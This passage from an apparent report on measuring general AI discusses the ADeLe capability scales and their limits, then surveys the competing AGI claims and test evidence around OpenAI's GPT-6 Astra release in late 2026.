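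The obvious improvement would be to rate the demands of real work tasks with the same rubrics as the test questions, so that a company could check whether a system reaches the level a task needs. The researchers didn't do this because most jobs have no collection of written tasks to rate, and asking employees to rate every task would take too long. GDPval has written tasks for 44 occupations, so it might be a good place to start.

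### Are the scales independent?

Zhou and colleagues count two capabilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably need a lot of one but not the other, even if existing questions usually need both. Most of the correlations between demands in ADeLe are low or moderate. Only two are above 0.8, the correlation of learning and abstraction with logical reasoning and its correlation with metacognition.

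The ability scores are less independent than the scales. A question rated 4 for both logic and abstraction counts towards both curves, because neither demand is higher than the other. A model that fails such questions only because of poor logic will therefore also get a lower score for abstraction. Estimating all the capabilities together, as Prunty and colleagues did, reduces this problem but can't separate two demands that always rise and fall together. Separating them would require questions that are hard on one scale and easy on the others.

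Zhou and colleagues found that a predictor using unguessability and only five of the 18 scales did almost as well on new benchmarks as one using the full set, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.75. They still advise against dropping the other scales, because different scales matter for different models. They also note that the reasoning scales might not have shown much difference between models before reasoning models appeared, so a tester who had removed them would have missed the change when those models arrived.

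### Can a model rate fairly?

GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the 15 models that answered them. If it underestimated the demands of questions that confused it, its rating errors would tend to fall on the questions it got wrong. Zhou and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o's disagreements with the human consensus correlated with its wrong answers. The average correlation over the 18 scales was −0.06, which they take as a sign that the two are mostly unrelated.

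But this average combines positive and negative correlations, from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for the applied sciences. With 50 questions per scale, about one of the 18 correlations would fall beyond ±0.28 by chance, but five do. There may be a connection on some scales, but the samples are too small to be sure.

Using a different rater is a better check. When DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, rated the questions, the predictions were almost as good. GPT-4o's results were still the easiest to predict, so this wasn't because GPT-4o had rated its own test. A much smaller Llama model gave somewhat worse ratings and predictions. Two large models may still share a bias because they learned from similar text, and people checked only 900 of the 289,944 ratings. Prunty and colleagues used raters from two companies, but one rater, Gemini 3 Flash, was also among the six systems they tested and came second.

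Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to filter the battery, removing the 16 percent of questions to which it gave the lowest rating for clarity, objectivity or accuracy of the reference answer. A person reviewed 50 of the questions whose reference answers GPT-4o had rated least accurate, and agreed with 32 percent of its ratings, disagreed with 6 percent and was unsure about the rest. The filter may therefore have removed some good questions.

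### Capabilities that no question demands

A rating can only describe demands that are present in the questions. In ADeLe, most questions are rated 0 for understanding other minds and for spatial reasoning. No question in the workplace study reached level 5 on any of the eight merged capabilities. The curves therefore provide little evidence of how a system would do on harder tasks of these kinds.

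ADeLe doesn't include memory as a capability. Memory is on the OECD's list, but it isn't among the seven abilities that Zhou and colleagues adapted for language models. ADeLe would therefore not have revealed that GPT-5 can't store anything from one session to the next, which *A Definition of AGI* found by testing for it. A tester could write a rubric for long-term memory and apply it to all 16,108 questions. Nearly every rating would presumably be 0, which would show the gap in the battery, but measuring the capability would still require new tasks that last for days.

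A capability that isn't on anyone's list is harder to notice. One clue would be a group of questions that a model gets wrong even though they have low ratings on every scale. The supplement includes questions that GPT-4o failed even though both it and the human raters had rated the main demand at level 3 or below. Zhou and colleagues suspect that other demands on their list were close to the model's limits. If many such failures had something else in common, that might be the missing capability.

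## One system, many verdicts: GPT-6 Astra and the AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within a week people were judging it by many of the tests described so far and several others.

At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". When they pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he thought Astra qualified but would let others decide, as Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans*. OpenAI's launch post doesn't call Astra AGI.

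Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI had trained Astra on about 100,000 Nvidia chips. In March, Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but his new post didn't mention that definition, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). Brockman shared the post and added that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one" (quoted in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Business Today, 2026), which suggests that his claim didn't depend on a particular test result.

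OpenAI could have used the definition in its charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that this definition requires both breadth and autonomy, and that Astra is more autonomous than any earlier OpenAI model. But a lot of valuable work is physical, and the launch post doesn't compare Astra with human workers. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, who studies AI evaluation, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra.

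### The AGI Society's comparison

Neither Brockman nor Huang had named a test, so the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal, looked at the tests that researchers had proposed. Its 10 September report, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, compares the public evidence on Astra with those tests and notes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

The table sorts the main entries by type. The last column covers the results available at launch from OpenAI and ARC Prize, and the AGI Society's note on two older tests.

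| Type | Test | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Broad battery | ARC-AGI-3 | Full result |
| Broad battery | Nilsson's employment test, Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Partial, from related benchmarks |
| Broad battery | GAIA (practical questions for an AI assistant), Atari games | None |
| Decomposition | Psychometric tests, Levels of AGI | Scores on separate skills, but no profile |
| Single challenge | Imitation Game, Lovelace Test | From earlier GPT models only |
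| Single challenge | Coffee test, Robot Student Test, driving | None |

To pass Alan Turing's Imitation Game, a machine has to converse like a person. To pass the Lovelace Test, it has to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. A newer model would probably converse at least as well as its predecessors, so evidence from those earlier models is reasonable for the Imitation Game. It is less convincing for the Lovelace Test, which depends on how the particular system works.

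The evidence is most limited for capability decomposition. Astra has no published capability profile, and a high score on unfamiliar games can't rule out a score of zero for long-term memory.

### From 98 percent to 41 percent

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists dozens of scores. They are near the maximum in mathematics but much lower on several tests of long tasks that involve using software.

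| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks in real software | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work on the command line | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Multi-step office workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |

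OSWorld gives partial credit, so 72.6 percent isn't the share of tasks that Astra finished. OpenAI reports each model's best result across all reasoning settings, so a customer who chooses a cheaper setting may get worse results.

The post compares Astra only with other AI models on these tests. Without a human baseline, Astra's 41.4 percent on AutomationBench could be above or below what a typical office worker would score. The rise from 18.1 percent shows rapid progress but doesn't show how far Astra still has to go. ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline, which is one reason it was so prominent in the debate.

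Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another objection from outside researchers, who warn that Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That may be true of some benchmarks, but it is a poor explanation for the 99.9 percent score on ARC-AGI-3, because the harness for that run gave no hints about the games.

Astra trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on at least one broad measure, scoring 61.2 to Fable's 65.7 on the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in OpenAI's table. Anyone who called Astra AGI because of its overall ability would have had to consider the label for Fable 5.1 as well.

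### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks. The list set the terms of a bet, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which he had published in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

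Marcus and Brundage expected ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks and experts another two. The last four would stretch even the most proficient people. The order of the list suggests this division:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
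| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from plain instructions |
| Most proficient people | Write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The list is a short, broad battery of tasks, chosen for difficulty and variety. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. A program built for one task would be of little use for most of the others. Under the rules, the successes also shouldn't come from ten completely separate systems. Some tailoring is allowed within reason, say a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task.

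The number of tasks adds little to the evidence. Even if they were a random sample of everything people can do, a system with an even chance on each one would pass at least eight with probability

$$\frac{45+10+1}{1024} \approx 5.5\%$$

because there are 45 ways to pass exactly eight, ten ways to pass nine and one way to pass all ten. Eight passes would therefore barely rule out a system that fails at half of what people can do. The case for the list has to rest on how hard and how varied the tasks are.

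Eight is also a high threshold, which nearly every human would fail to meet. A system that could do everything on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do would score only six, so it would still need two of the four hardest tasks. Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI. That seems right for the prizewinning book and the Nobel-calibre discovery. Even the obituaries have to match the quality of those in the *New York Times*, which would be hard for an ordinary adult.

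Marcus's own count varied. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him as writing after the launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Business Today reports that he said Astra met one or two. The judges don't seem to have ruled on any of them yet.

Learning new video games is one of the stronger candidates, given Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, though those games are small and have no time pressure. Another is converting proofs into a form that a computer can check, which Astra did for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The clarified rules of the bet suggest a broader test, with 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and no failures. For legal briefs, OpenAI quotes an executive at the legal AI company Harvey, who compares Astra's approach to that of a discerning lawyer. This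 praise from a business customer doesn't establish that Astra never invents a case. The launch results include no test of following a film or writing a novel.

### General, but how good?

Some people think AGI arrived long before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. By his account, the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is narrow despite being superhuman. The reasoning, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, is that predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a model that learns to do it well can also attempt tasks nobody trained it for. On this view, today's models are better than those of 2023 but have no stronger claim to be called AGI.

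The distinction is useful, but it makes AGI a much weaker claim than matching people at every kind of task. A model that attempts everything and does most of it badly would qualify. Forrester also sets a low threshold. It says Astra has reached "competent" AGI, the first of four stages, in which a system works within a specific domain under close supervision and can notice gaps in its knowledge but not reliably fill them. A system that needs close supervision in one domain doesn't meet OpenAI's definition of AGI.

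Two researchers who helped establish the field apply stricter standards. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra helps him get more done but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do. Both standards seem too strict for human-level intelligence. Most people can't do anything that Goertzel couldn't, and a system that learned as efficiently as a person would fail Bach's test. Bach's complaint about training data is harder to dismiss, since Chollet's definition also takes prior experience into account.

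Aguilera Briones shows that whether current AI counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. The study applies several kinds of definition to the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of AGI, psychological profiles or the efficient learning of new skills didn't, and economic definitions gave no clear answer because there was too little evidence of AI replacing workers.

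That study's evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and part of it is out of date. Its verdict on learning new skills was based partly on low scores on ARC-AGI-2, where Astra has since scored 95 percent. That result removes one argument against calling current systems AGI, though it doesn't prove that they qualify.

Economists can also look for AGI in real interest rates. Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia told Roytburg that AGI should raise these rates, because each percentage point of extra economic growth should add about a point to them. Astra's release hardly moved them. This is evidence about how investors expect AI to affect the economy, and that effect could stay modest for years even if Astra could match an educated adult at every mental task.

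### Which people, and which model?

The verdict also depends on which people Astra is compared with. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that there must be trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. Marcus and Brundage's list includes tasks that only a few of the world's best writers and scientists could do. Roytburg's article mixes the two standards by presenting that list, which includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, as things a well-educated adult can do.

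Failing at an easy task would count much more against generality than failing to win a Pulitzer. Walsh expected to find such failures but didn't name any in the interview. The argument would be much stronger with a list of easy tasks, like the prompts in Humanity's First Exam, that Astra had failed.

People also credited Astra with the work of other systems. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution within days of Huang's post, so it looked like support for the claim. But a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. The AGI Society notes more generally that abilities spread over several systems don't amount to one system that has them all.

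The same mistake can count against a model. Halperin, who thinks that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", described asking an AI to move some old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but only after three hours of supervision. But the model was GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had designed Astra to be much better at using a computer.

### The argument in late 2026

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November, but nobody seems to have assessed either against the full range of proposed tests. That month, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which shifted the debate to superintelligence. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while AI still can't drive everywhere without help despite billions of hours of data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical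 Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes a reader's reply that the teenager has had 17 years of training.

LeCun's objection is strong if general intelligence includes physical skill. It is weaker against *A Definition of AGI*, which leaves such skills out, and against the bet, which excludes physical tasks so that the result won't depend on hardware.

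Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued from the proof that if AI can do the hardest mathematics, it is held back in other fields mainly by a lack of context and practical knowledge, not of raw intelligence (in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the opposite possibility, that the ability behind such proofs doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and a model could prove great theorems but struggle to plan a wedding. Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work, which no model passed that month, fits the second view better, though missing context could explain some of those failures too.

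The proof could also count towards the bet's task of making a Nobel-calibre discovery. But the bet requires little or no human involvement, and Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude, so the judges would have to decide how much his help mattered.

Shane Legg of Google DeepMind still expects AGI in the future. In late November, he raised his estimate of the probability that it will arrive before 2028 from 50 to 65 percent, according to Inc. Russia.
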